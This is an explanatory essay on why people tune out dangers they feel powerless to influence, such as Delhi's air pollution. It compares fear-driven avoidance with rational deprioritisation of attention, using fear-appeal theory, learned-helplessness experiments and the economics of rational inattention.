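# Why People Tune Out Threats They Feel Powerless to Influence

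## What it means to tune out a threat, and two explanations for it

People often stop paying attention to dangers they believe they cannot affect. They skip the war news, put off a test for an incurable disease, or scroll past a pollution warning. Economists, psychologists, and researchers in communication and information science have studied this behaviour under names such as information avoidance, defensive avoidance and strategic ignorance, and they disagree about why it happens. One explanation is that fear is hard to bear when people can do nothing about the danger, so they avoid thinking about it. The other is that attention is limited, and a danger nobody can change deserves little of it.

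We can try both explanations on Delhi. In 2024 the city's air averaged 108.3 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, particles fine enough to lodge deep in the lungs. That is more than 20 times the recommended level, according to an article that AQLI (2025), the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, reproduced. The New Indian Express reported in *Delhi releases missing Diwali-night data* (2026) that the worst reading after the Diwali festival in November 2026 passed 3,700. The authorities released the figures nearly a day after readings had vanished from several monitoring stations.

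Suppose a Delhi resident used to check the air quality index every morning and read articles about crop fires and lung disease, but now does neither. Saikat Kumar Bose, a news editor at the broadcaster NDTV, described many such people in *Well Done, Delhi* (2025). The morning check had been a ritual, but it became "immaterial", Bose wrote, because the number stayed in the same range every day and people no longer trusted it after reports of tampering. Residents with money bought purifiers or left the city for a week or two, and those without such options "have stopped caring".

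Emotional shutdown means disengaging from a danger to escape the fear or helplessness it causes. In this explanation, the resident looks at the number, feels dread, finds nothing to do about it, and learns not to look. A 28-year-old named Shweta told The Quint, an Indian news site, that when she looks out of her window "the dreary grey fills me with more dread" and that she does not know how to fix it. Such dread is an anticipatory emotion, felt now about an outcome that has not yet happened. The illness may be decades away, but the resident can relieve this morning's dread by closing the app.

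The same resident might also close the app without feeling any distress. Her bus leaves at eight whatever the number is, she cannot afford a purifier, and she has already decided whether to wear a mask. The reading has no value of information, meaning that it can't be expected to improve her decisions, so she spends the two minutes on something else. This is rational deprioritisation, which means giving a danger little attention because attending to it would not change enough to justify the effort. The reasons Bose reports (the number never changes, and nobody trusts it) fit this explanation better than the emotional one, although "stopped caring" fits both.

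Here "rational" describes a reason for looking away and is not praise, since emotional shutdown can also serve a person well. In *Information Avoidance*, a review of the economic and psychological research, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding information that one expects to harm one's well-being. Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in a review of the same title, complain that researchers have mostly treated avoidance as a defect when it may be a way of coping or of setting priorities. But coping and setting priorities are different, and we can't tell which the resident is doing just by showing that she is better off without the news.

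### Control, and beliefs about control

Both explanations depend on perceived control, a person's belief about how much action can change a danger or its effect on them. A Delhi resident cannot clean the city's air, for example, but she can reduce its effect on her by wearing a good mask. *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control* (Balietti, Budjan and colleagues, 2023) includes this belief in an economic model where no one can influence the bad event itself. In the model, perceived control is the share of the harm, from 0 to 1, that a person believes full protective effort would remove. The published version, *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action* (2026), uses the term perceived efficacy for the same belief.

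People can be wrong to believe they are powerless. The Hindustan Times reported in *Delhi chokes on its outdoor plans as AQI hits hazardous levels* (2026) that people in Delhi were cancelling cycling trips, moving classes online and exercising indoors that November. People therefore have some control over their exposure, at least if their work and homes allow it. A resident who has never heard that masks help perceives little control over exposure but has more. Balietti and colleagues make the same point about diseases that doctors could treat if they caught them early, but for which people still put off screening.

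Perceived control includes response efficacy, the belief that a protective action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A person can have one without the other. For example, a street vendor may be sure that a tight-fitting mask filters the particles but also sure that she cannot wear one through a ten-hour shift. A more comfortable mask might help her, but more evidence about filters would not.

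Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can change the outcome. It may well be the kind of efficacy that matters most for polluted air, because a pollution figure that can't change what a resident does that day might still be useful if it changes her vote. *Pollution & politics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites research suggesting that personalised information about exposure makes voters give air quality a significantly higher political priority. A resident who tunes out because she can do nothing alone may be overlooking what she could do as one of several million voters. She may also have reason to doubt that acting together would work. Bose describes residents who gathered to protest at the India Gate monument, only for the police to promptly load them onto buses and drive them away.

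### Dangers beyond control and dangers beyond understanding

A danger people cannot control differs from one they cannot understand, but writers on the subject often confuse the two. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that the public's judgements of risk vary along two main dimensions. "Dread" covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. "Unknown" covers risks that seem new, unobservable and slow to show their harm. Handguns and coal-mining accidents ranked high on dread but were familiar. Saccharin and fluoride in drinking water seemed obscure but not dreadful, and nuclear reactor accidents seemed both obscure and dreadful.

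Witte, a communication researcher, links the unknown dimension to low efficacy, because people who know little about a hazard do not know what would reduce it. The link is plausible but loose, since Slovic had put lack of control under dread, and Witte concedes that the fit is imperfect. Radon shows why the unknown dimension and low efficacy need to be separated. This invisible gas seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, so it should score high on "unknown", yet a householder can test for it simply and cheaply. Delhi's smog is the reverse case, because anyone can see it and most residents know roughly where it comes from, but no single resident can stop it.

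Someone rationing her attention may tune out a danger because it takes too much effort to understand, or because she thinks nothing can be done about it. A plain explanation could regain her attention in the first case but not in the second. Fear complicates this, because not knowing can itself be painful. According to *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (2026), a review of research on emotion and ignorance, people sometimes put off facing useful but painful truths, and at other times seek out distressing, useless information just to end the uncertainty. So a frightened person may turn to the news because she doesn't understand a danger.

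### Four states that look alike from outside

A resident who ignores smog may not know that it is dangerous, in which case she has not tuned anything out. Golman and colleagues count avoidance as "active" only if the person knows the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free.

She may refuse to find out, leaving the medical report unopened or declining the lung test. This is information avoidance, which means acting to prevent or delay learning something that is available and may be unwelcome.

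A person may know about a threat and not think about it. In *Willful Inattention*, Wojtowicz, Molnar and colleagues argue that this describes many cases researchers had attributed to wilful ignorance. A wilfully ignorant person wants to keep her beliefs as they are, whereas a wilfully inattentive person may have quite accurate beliefs but avoids dwelling on them because it hurts. Golman and colleagues give the example of someone who knows their bank account is empty and still would rather not log in. Someone who avoids thinking about air pollution in this way would do well on a quiz about it. Attention also comes in degrees, and a separate paper, *Willful inattention* (2025), defines the behaviour as attention that falls below a person's usual baseline because they want to avoid something. This definition is useful because someone who merely had better things to do would have no reason to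 give a threat less attention than other unimportant matters.

Finally, she may think about the danger but not act. Bashir Ahmad Mir, a 60-year-old carpet seller, runs in a Delhi park every day although the air hurts his eyes. "I know the pollution is bad for me but I have no choice," he says in ABC News' *Park regulars in New Delhi's Lodhi Garden*. Mir has not tuned out. If he took fewer precautions because harm seemed likely whatever he did, that would be fatalism. Another regular in the same park, Vanita Pathak, keeps hearing the advice to stay indoors but does not feel that going there is harmful. Her case is harder to classify. She has the information but draws a milder conclusion from it, and Golman and colleagues list biased interpretation among the tactics people use to avoid information they already have.

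Researchers define information avoidance differently. Golman and colleagues exclude people who ignore something to save attention, because attending to it would have taken effort. Hicks and colleagues define it as any practice that moderates a person's contact with information, which includes people who are frightened and people who are just busy. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a resident who closes an app is avoiding information.

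### Why the link with control settles nothing

An experiment by Balietti and colleagues shows the difficulty. They gave 2,031 people in India general information about air pollution and its effects on health, then showed a treatment group a list of simple protective measures, which raised perceived control. Everyone chose whether to see the average loss of life expectancy in their region, and those who saw it were asked to recall it after an unrelated task. The list did not change how many people refused to see the figure, but it reduced the share who failed to recall it from 27% to 20%.

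One explanation is that masks and purifiers made the figure less frightening, so people no longer needed to push it out of mind. Another is that the list made the figure useful, and people remember what they can use. Balietti and colleagues measured only whether people recalled the figure, and did not say whether failures came from inattention, biased processing or deliberate forgetting. Any finding that engagement rises with control fits both explanations, because people who avoid frightening information and people who ignore information they can't use would both pay attention again once there was something they could do. Evidence is more informative where the explanations predict different behavior, and there are at least four such cases.

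### Four tests

The most direct test is to offer people information that takes no money or effort to get and see who refuses it. Someone who dreads the answer gains by refusing, while someone saving attention does not. In the control group of the Indian experiment, 8% declined a free figure. But someone saving attention might also refuse out of indifference, so a better test charges people for refusing. Golman and colleagues describe a study in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two herpes viruses, and some gave up $10 to avoid a result, which saving attention does not explain.

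Even so, the test can mislead in both directions. No information is quite free, because reading it takes a moment. People also refuse it for reasons that have little to do with fear of the danger, such as wanting an excuse for selfish behaviour. Accepting it does not prove that they are calm, either. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, separate three motives: use in decisions, curiosity, and the wish to savour good news and ignore bad. Curiosity can lead a frightened person to look, or an economiser to read about a danger she can do nothing about.

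One way to test the two explanations is to make a threat more severe while people have no control over it. Someone who tunes out to save effort should respond no differently. In the model that Balietti and colleagues use, the protective effort worth making is proportional to perceived control multiplied by the severity of the harm, so severity has no effect when control is zero. Someone who tunes out from fear should feel more dread and have more reason to look away. Where people have some control, the two predictions can be opposite, since the person saving effort should pay more attention as the stakes rise. Witte distinguishes danger control, which means acting to reduce the danger, from fear control, which means reducing the fear by denial, distraction or dismissal. With efficacy fixed at a moderate level, Witte expects a growing threat to motivate people up to a "critical point" and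 then to make them give up on the danger and manage their fear.

The herpes study seems to support the fear explanation. Both viruses are incurable, but 16% of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result for the one they thought more serious, compared with 5% for the milder one. *The Comfort of Not Knowing*, the University of Zurich's account of the air-pollution study, reports that people are generally more likely to avoid information when the possible consequences are more serious. But people have some control over herpes, since someone who knows the result can protect a partner. Shame may also explain some of the difference, because the virus whose result people avoided more is the one that Golman and colleagues describe as a sexually transmitted disease. It is hard to set up a study in which people have no control at all, and people who hear that a danger is worse may also infer that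 less can be done about it.

A third way to tell the explanations apart is to look at the direction of people's mistakes. Someone who has stopped following news about air quality will get things wrong. Her errors should fall on both sides of the truth if she has no motive behind them, but she should tend to underestimate the danger if she is protecting herself from fear. In experiments by Brock and Balloun, which Golman and colleagues recount, participants could press a button to clear the static from a recorded speech. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than one that supported it. People who listen selectively like this will end up with reassuring beliefs.

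Someone who tunes out a threat to save effort can also end up with overly optimistic beliefs about it. If the resident can do nothing about the air, a rosy view of it does her no harm, and she has no reason to spend effort correcting it. Optimism also occurs where there is little fear to escape. American householders assumed that their radon levels were lower than average, and Witte attributes their inaction to feeling too little threat. A frightened person, meanwhile, may exaggerate the harm instead of playing it down. She may decide that her lungs are already ruined and use that hopelessness as a reason to stop thinking about the harm.

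The last test is how people behave over time. An economiser has a reason to check on a threat now and then, because her control over it can change if purifiers get cheaper, a treatment appears or a government falls. When it does change, she should start paying attention again. Someone escaping dread has a reason to avoid even a quick check, and so may miss the remedy. The timing of people's checks can therefore help tell the two apart. Golman and colleagues report that investors look at their portfolios less when the stock market is down. When it was up, investors were more likely to log in several times over a weekend, although the market was closed and the later visits could show them nothing new, so the timing followed pleasure more closely than usefulness.

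Here too, other explanations are possible. If change is rare enough, an economiser may sensibly stop checking, or rely on a friend to mention it. A frightened person may also re-engage after hearing of a remedy, since in Witte's theory people who believe they can avert a threat shift from managing their fear to managing the danger. The two differ in whether they were still looking before they heard the good news, and researchers can see that only by following the same people over time.

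## Psychological theories of shutdown and the shock experiments behind them

The most detailed theory of how fear without a remedy makes people look away comes from research on frightening health messages, known as fear appeals. According to Worthington's *Fear Appeals*, the theory these researchers use most is the extended parallel process model, which Witte published in 1992. Worthington explains it with a message about icy pavements on a university campus, which warns that falls cause more than 1,500 deaths and 300,000 injuries a year and recommends wearing ice cleats.

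A student who reads the warning first appraises the threat by considering how bad a fall would be (severity) and how likely she is to have one (susceptibility). A student in Florida may agree that falls on ice are dangerous but see no chance of having one, so she ignores the warning and never thinks about cleats. A student in Alaska feels at risk, so she reads on and appraises efficacy by considering whether cleats prevent falls and whether she could find, afford and use them. If she thinks they would work and she could use them, she accepts the advice and can act to control the danger. If she thinks cleats are useless or too expensive, she is still afraid but sees no way to reduce the danger, so she reduces her fear instead. She might decide that the warning is exaggerated, or think about something else when she crosses campus.

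In Witte's model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they protect themselves or become defensive. A more frightening message should therefore make confident students more likely to buy cleats and make the others more defensive. Worthington advises against frightening people unless they already believe they can protect themselves or the message can convince them of it. Researchers who pool the experiments still disagree about how often frightening messages work.

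In Witte's model, the Florida student ignores the warning calmly, while the Alaskan who can't afford cleats ignores it defensively. The model excludes the person the rational explanation describes, a student who thinks falls are serious and likely, believes she can do nothing about them, and calmly gets on with her day. Witte assumes that people who perceive a high threat will be afraid, so in the model anyone who disregards a serious danger for lack of a remedy must be managing fear. A questionnaire that records high threat, low efficacy and little attention cannot test that assumption, because both explanations predict the same answers.

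The order of the two appraisals may matter too. People could reasonably save effort by considering efficacy first, since a student who already knows she can't get cleats has no use for the accident figures. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, varied the order in a Red Cross online course on preventing chronic disease. They assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to see the threats alone, the threats followed by coping advice, or the advice followed by the threats. The three versions did not differ significantly in their effects. But the researchers had excluded 45 participants who spent less than five seconds on pages with text or videos, and some of those may have been people who tuned out.

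### How the model developed

Witte drew on several older theories, which differ in how much they attribute to fear. In the 1950s the psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley treated fear as a drive, rather like hunger. A threat puts people in an unpleasant state, and they adopt whatever response relieves it, whether that is taking the precaution the message recommends or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

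In 1970, Howard Leventhal proposed that people who hear a warning deal with the danger and with their own fear in separate, parallel processes. A smoker, for example, might plan to quit and also try to calm down. In his account, people could take precautions without being driven by fear, or calm themselves without becoming any safer. His framework did not specify when efforts to control fear would override efforts to control the danger.

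Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory of 1975 left fear mostly aside. As Zhao and Liu (2021) summarise it in *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance*, people judge how severe the situation is and then how capable their response would be. Rogers thus identified the beliefs that a message has to change. His first version multiplied severity, likelihood and response efficacy, so someone convinced that no precaution works should be no more motivated by a terrible danger than by a mild one. Balietti and colleagues' economic model has the same property. Rogers dropped the multiplication in 1983 and added self-efficacy. His theory explains why people without a remedy do nothing, but it gives no particular reason why they would deny the danger.

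Witte's 1992 article, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, combined Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's beliefs and added the missing rule that people switch to controlling their fear when perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy. The rule is clear enough to test, but the tests have not settled much. Moussaoui and colleagues quote the communication researcher Paul Mongeau, who thought the field had not advanced since 1984, when he and Franklin Boster concluded that "none of the fear appeal explanations are consistent with the available evidence".

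### Coping with the problem or with the feeling

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman described a similar pair of appraisals for stress in general, which Lumen Learning's online textbook summarises. In primary appraisal a person judges whether something is a threat, and in secondary appraisal whether she has any effective way to manage it. Stress is likely when the threat seems extreme, or when she has few or no options. Lazarus and Folkman (1984) distinguished problem-focused coping, which tries to change the source of the stress, from emotion-focused coping, which tries to reduce the distress. A Delhi resident uses problem-focused coping when she buys an air purifier, and emotion-focused coping when she closes the air quality app because the number upsets her.

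Designers of health campaigns see fear control as a failure because the message did not work. Lazarus and Folkman, by contrast, thought people tend to manage their feelings when they judge that nothing can be done, and that this can be a sensible response. Their theory does not predict whether such people stop paying attention to the threat. A frightened resident could manage her fear by talking to her neighbours or praying, but also by reading everything she can find about lung disease.

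Moussaoui and colleagues list four forms of fear control, drawn from earlier work: avoidance, denial, suppression (trying not to think about the threat) and reappraisal (explaining it away, for example by trusting that doctors will find a cure). Participants in their study who felt more able to protect themselves suppressed and reappraised less, as Witte's model implies, but they denied the threat more. Perhaps people who feel capable of living healthily also find the warnings exaggerated. Only suppression was associated with a weaker intention to change. The study did not measure avoidance, the form closest to tuning out, because it is difficult to measure in an online survey.

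Zhao and Liu compare the two explanations under other names. Under the "information sufficiency" principle, people use as little mental effort as they can and stop looking when they have enough information to make a judgement. Under the "fear-control" principle, they weigh a danger against their ability to cope and retreat if the danger is too much. Zhao and Liu suggest that sufficiency may govern ordinary reading about risks and that fear control may take over when a threat is acute. This is plausible, but their evidence cannot confirm it. They surveyed 1,946 people in China in February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that those who believed more strongly in masks and hand-washing avoided news of the virus less. This result fits both principles, because the belief could have made the news either more bearable or more useful.

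### Dogs that stopped trying

A survey can measure how much control people believe they have, but to find out what a lack of control does, an experimenter has to remove control while keeping the harm the same. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found a way to do this as graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania. Two senior students in their laboratory had noticed by accident that dogs given a series of unavoidable shocks later failed to escape shocks that other dogs easily escaped.

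Control has a precise meaning in this work. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define an animal as controlling an outcome if some response of its own changes the outcome's probability:

P(outcome | response) ≠ P(outcome | no response)

If a shock stops half the time when a dog presses a panel and a fifth of the time when it does not, the dog has some control. If the shock stops half the time either way, pressing the panel gives the dog no control, and if the same is true of everything else it can do, the shock is uncontrollable. Perceived control is a belief about how much control one has, which may differ from the actual amount.

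In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier tested three groups of eight dogs. They strapped the first group into a harness and gave each dog 64 shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received 64 shocks in the same harness, each lasting as long as the first group's average for that trial, but pressing the panel did nothing. These dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, a shock began ten seconds later, and the dog could avoid or end it by jumping over the barrier.

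Six of the eight dogs (75%) that could not control the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. None of the dogs that had controlled their shocks did so badly, and only one of the dogs without earlier shocks did. The two shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference between them came from control. When Seligman and Maier retested the six failing dogs a week later, five still failed every time.

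Each group had only eight dogs, but the result held up in larger numbers. Between 1965 and 1969 the researchers studied about 150 dogs after inescapable shock. Two thirds became helpless, and the rest escaped normally. The helpless dogs were able to jump the barrier. Some crossed it between trials, and a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across when the experimenters opened the door at the end of the session.

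Seligman and Maier explained the dogs' passivity mainly by expectation rather than fear. They argued that an animal tries to escape because it expects trying to help, and that these dogs had learned in the harness that nothing they did affected the shocks and carried this expectation into the box. On this account, the dogs made no effort because they expected no benefit, which is closer to rational deprioritisation than to emotional shutdown. But the expectation was now false, and the dogs were slow to correct it. Some of them jumped, ended the shock, and on later trials went back to sitting through it. An animal that was only saving effort would have jumped again once it found that jumping worked.

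Earlier experience of control protected the dogs. In a second experiment, dogs that learned to jump the barrier before their inescapable shocks kept escaping afterwards, and they also pressed the useless panels more often in the harness. Seligman and Maier then gave nine more dogs their first shocks in the box but no way to end them. These dogs later did as badly as dogs that had never been in the box, so the protection came from control rather than familiarity with the box.

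Experiments with people soon followed. Earlier studies had used electric shocks, but Hiroto (1974) used a loud noise. One group of college students could stop it by pushing a button, a second heard it regardless of what they did, and a third heard nothing. All three groups then faced a noise that they could stop by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most of the students who had been unable to stop the first noise sat and put up with the second. Hiroto also told half of the students that the second task depended on skill and half that it depended on chance. Those who believed it was chance tended to do poorly regardless of which group they had been in, so hearing that they had no control was enough to make some people try less.

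Maier and Seligman thought helplessness also made it harder to notice control. In one experiment, students solved anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. Among those who were not depressed, students who had sat through inescapable noise needed about seven correct answers in a row before they saw the pattern, and the others needed about four. In another experiment, students sorted cards against the clock and estimated their chances of succeeding next time. Most changed their estimates a good deal after each success or failure. Students who had been through inescapable noise hardly did, as if their own skill had nothing to do with the result. (In this case they were right, because the experimenter had fixed the results in advance.)

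### Passivity as the default

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original explanation of helplessness was backwards. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, which comes mainly from rats. One rat can end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, while a paired rat receives the same shock but can't end it. In both rats, the shock excites serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and these cells can suppress escape and heighten fear. If the rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and quiets the cells.

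Two experiments support this account. When the researchers switched off the prefrontal region in rats that had control, the rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but were later as helpless as rats without control. When they activated the region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped normally. Baratta and colleagues conclude that animals learn that they have control but do not need to learn passivity, because prolonged shock produces it unless the brain detects control.

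This also explains some of the timing. Helplessness after a single session of shocks usually fades within two or three days, which fits a temporary oversensitivity in cells better than a lesson the animal has learned about the world. The protection from having had control lasts much longer. Rats that controlled their shocks at 35 days old were still resistant to the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

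The revision makes helplessness look less like a reasoned response and more like an emotional one. In the 1967 account, a dog gave up because it had learned that trying was useless, whereas in the new account prolonged harm makes an animal passive and fearful even if it has learned no such thing. If something similar holds for people, a Delhi resident could become passive about smog without ever deciding that nothing works, and cleaning the air in one room might help her more than being told not to despair. But this extrapolates a long way from rats in a wheel box, and control does not remove all the stress. In Baratta and colleagues' experiment, stress hormones and bodily arousal rose just as much in rats that could stop the shock as in rats that could not.

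Until recently, almost all of this research used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but having control did not protect them afterwards, apparently because they learned the response as a habit, using a different brain circuit. When the researchers pushed them towards the circuit that males use, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues do not know whether people show a similar difference.

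Some researchers have not accepted the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a commentary, welcomes the use of brain research to test a psychological theory but argues that Maier and Seligman do not have enough evidence to deny that helplessness can be learned. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025), a review, still describes helplessness as something an animal may learn from repeated failed attempts to cope. The human experiments fit that view in one respect, since Hiroto's instructions about chance made people try less without any additional noise. Perhaps people can become passive both through learning and without it.

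### Listening for the shock

Seligman and Maier's dogs could give up trying to escape the shocks but had no way to ignore them. To study attention, experimenters have to give people something else to attend to. In 1972 James Averill and Margery Rosenn studied people who were expecting a shock and could choose whether to listen for a warning signal. Some of them could avoid the shock if they heard the warning. Averill (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that the ways of coping, the chance to avoid the shock and the stress of waiting were related in complex ways. This prompted him to review other experiments, and he found that control can reduce stress, increase it or make no difference. One reader of the review accused him of encouraging reactionary politics by suggesting that control could be stressful. Averill thought psychologists shared a cultural bias in favour of control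 and tended to overlook the evidence against it.

In *Coping with Impending Stress* (1979), the psychologist Suzanne Miller gave people awaiting a possible shock a choice between monitoring signals that predicted it and listening to background music. They preferred to monitor the signals, particularly when they could avoid the shock, but to some extent even when they could not. Monitoring also made them more aroused, by their own account and on physiological measures, and the difference was greatest when they could not avoid the shock.

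The drop in monitoring fits both explanations, but the arousal is more informative. Monitoring for an unavoidable shock was itself stressful, as the emotional explanation requires, and Miller later argued that distraction helps people who cannot act because it takes their minds off the danger. Neither explanation predicts that many people would choose the signal even though it was useless and more stressful. Curiosity or a dislike of being caught by surprise may have been stronger than the wish to stay calm. People in a laboratory also have little else to do, and Muzak was no better use of their attention.

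Miller developed a questionnaire to measure how people differ in this respect. "Monitors" tend to seek information about a threat, and "blunters" tend to distract themselves. In *Monitoring and Blunting*, the 1987 article that introduced the scale, people with high monitoring or low blunting scores sought information about an expected shock, while people with low monitoring or high blunting scores chose distraction. The information seekers stayed anxious and aroused, and the others were able to relax. So distraction did reduce fear, at least for the people who chose it. But Miller did not assign people to either option, so we can't tell how monitors would have felt if they had been made to distract themselves.

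### What the theories predict for the four tests

Witte's model predicts that if refusing free information costs money, the people who pay to refuse it should be those who feel seriously threatened and see no remedy. Coping theory makes a weaker prediction, because a frightened person can manage her feelings without refusing, for instance by hearing a test result with a friend beside her. Miller's work implies that a group average could hide opposite reactions, with blunters paying to stay ignorant and monitors willing to pay to know. A helpless person should do neither, because helplessness is a failure to start doing things, even things that would bring relief. Some participants in the herpes study paid to avoid a result, which counts against helplessness as an explanation, and also against the idea that people refuse information to save attention.

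Witte's model predicts that people will look away more as an uncontrollable danger becomes more severe. Rogers's original theory and the 1967 account of helplessness predict no change, which fits Seligman and Maier's observation that helpless dogs failed to escape even from stronger shocks. A study that varies severity may therefore fail to distinguish people who have learned to be helpless from people who are sensibly saving their attention. In the revised account of helplessness, however, a longer or harsher experience could itself produce more passivity.

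Researchers can now study the severity of a threat and people's control over it together while measuring attention directly. *Acting upon threat* (2026) describes a design in which participants view pictures while waiting for a strong or a weak shock. On some trials they can escape the shock by pressing the space bar quickly, and on others they cannot. The researchers record eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. If fear makes people look away, they should do so most when the shock is strong and inescapable.

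The theories also predict different mistakes. People controlling their fear should hold beliefs that are too reassuring. Blunters who listen to music should miss information, but they need not miss more bad news than good. Helpless people should be wrong about how much their own actions can help. A helpless resident might know exactly how harmful the smog is but underestimate how much a mask would protect her. Having wrongly concluded that nothing works, she might then sensibly spend no more time on the subject, so helplessness can lead to rational deprioritisation.

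In Witte's model, people should re-engage once they believe in a remedy, but helpless people may hear about one, or even try it successfully, and still not change their minds. The students who needed extra anagrams to see the pattern were slow to change their minds like this. In the revised account, passivity after one bad experience should fade in days, and people who had control over earlier troubles should be less likely to give up. Blunters should start paying attention again when the threat has passed or when they can act. To tell a blunter from someone saving attention, a researcher would need to introduce a new remedy without announcing it and see who finds it.

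### From a shock to a distant danger

Baratta and colleagues explain why this research relies on shocks. An experimenter can start and stop a shock instantly, repeat it many times, and give two animals the same harm while only one of them controls it. Animals also learn to end a shock within minutes. The researchers see no obvious way to do the same with restraint, overcrowding or social defeat, let alone with smog or war. The shock experiments are therefore strong evidence that a lack of control, apart from the harm itself, can make animals and people stop trying, including in other situations where trying would work.

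The shock experiments are much weaker evidence about attention to public dangers. A shock hurts whether or not anyone attends to it, so looking away brings limited relief, whereas the Delhi resident can end the morning's dread by closing the app. Emotional shutdown might therefore be more common outside the laboratory than inside it. But so might rational deprioritisation, because the resident has a job and a family competing for her attention, while Miller's participants had only Muzak to distract them. The experiments also last minutes or days, so they cannot show what happens to people's feelings over years, such as the loss of emotion that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing.

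People also learn about their control over a public danger differently. A dog finds out within a few dozen shocks whether pressing a panel works, while a voter may never find out whether her vote made the air cleaner. She relies largely on what other people tell her, which may be wrong. Experimenters can create such false beliefs. In *Perceived control as a resilience factor* (2026), participants received shocks and bursts of noise in 45 trials and were told they could stop them by working out which key went with which shape. In fact, the researchers had decided in advance how long each burst would last. This lets them study perceived control when actual control is absent, but the belief still concerns only what one person can do alone. Unlike the dogs, people facing a public danger may have to persuade many others to act, and they often leave dangers that seem too complicated for them to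 a government.

The shock experiments are convincing because they compare two groups that suffer the same harm, only one of which can stop it. That comparison is hard to reproduce in a city. Neighbours in Delhi breathe the same outdoor air, and none of them can stop the smog. Some can reduce their exposure by buying a purifier, but they tend to have more money than those who can't, and money also affects how much time people have for the news and how much else they have to worry about.

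## The argument that ignoring an uncontrollable danger is a reasonable use of attention

Seligman and Maier's helpless dogs were making a mistake, because they could have escaped by jumping. A person who stops following a danger may not be making one. The case for tuning out has three premises:

1. Attention is scarce, so a person who spends it on one subject has less for others.
2. Information about a danger improves her decisions only if it could change what she does.
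3. For some dangers, nothing she could learn would change what she does.

If all three are true, following the news about such a danger takes up her attention without improving her decisions, so she should use that attention elsewhere.

Few people dispute that attention is scarce. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the economics of attention, starts from this remark. People disagree about how many dangers are beyond a person's influence, and about whether better decisions are the only reason to pay attention.

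### What a warning is worth

We can work out the value of information by comparing two people who face the same danger, only one of whom will learn in advance whether it is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 100, in money or any other unit. Protection costs 20 and removes a fraction e of the loss, so e measures how much control they have.

A person who gets no warning has to decide whether to buy protection without knowing if the danger is coming. Protection would save her 100e one time in ten, or 10e on average. That is at most 10, so she does not pay 20 for it, and her expected loss is 10.

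The person with a warning can buy protection only when she needs it. Doing so pays if 100e is more than 20, so e must be above 0.2. One time in ten she then spends 20 and saves 100e, and the value of knowing is

0.1 × (100e − 20)

If e is 0.2 or less, she would do nothing even if she knew the loss was coming, so knowing is worth nothing.

| Share of the loss that protection removes (e) | Expected cost without a warning | Expected cost with a warning | Value of knowing |
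|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

If following the news takes 4 units of time and effort, she is right to ignore it at e = 0.5 and wrong to ignore it at e = 0.9. The two choices are equally good at e = 0.6.

A bigger loss makes knowing more valuable only if she has some control. If the loss doubles to 200, knowing is still worth nothing at e = 0, but at e = 0.5 the value of knowing rises from 3 to 8, so she should start following the news.

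The value of knowing also depends on how accurate the news is. If the news predicts only six in ten of the losses, knowing is worth 4.2 at e = 0.9, barely enough to justify following it. Delhi residents who suspect the authorities of tampering with air-quality readings therefore have a reason to ignore the readings, even if they own good masks.

Someone with excellent control over a danger may not need the news either. If protection that removes nine tenths of the loss cost only 3, she would buy it without waiting for a warning. The news could then only save her the 3 in the nine cases out of ten when no loss comes. That saving is worth 2.7 on average, which is less than the news costs. People who ignore news to save attention may therefore ignore both the dangers they can do nothing about and the ones they have already dealt with. By contrast, people who avoid the news out of fear should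 find it easier to read once they are protected.

### Attention as a budget

In the example, the person either follows the news or does not. The economist Christopher Sims developed a more flexible account, called rational inattention, in which people choose how closely to attend to each subject. He first used it to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to economic events. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, which he measured using the method of Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory.

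Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, distinguishes the cost of getting information from the effort of taking it in. For most people, a newspaper or an internet connection costs little compared with the effort of using the information to make decisions. People therefore leave free information unused, as when a Delhi resident ignores a free air quality app.

In the version that Maćkowiak and colleagues set out, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

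expected payoff of her decisions − λ × information processed

where λ is the price of attention and information is the amount of uncertainty she removes. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. Learning whether a 10% loss is coming removes slightly less than half a bit, because she was already fairly sure that it wasn't.

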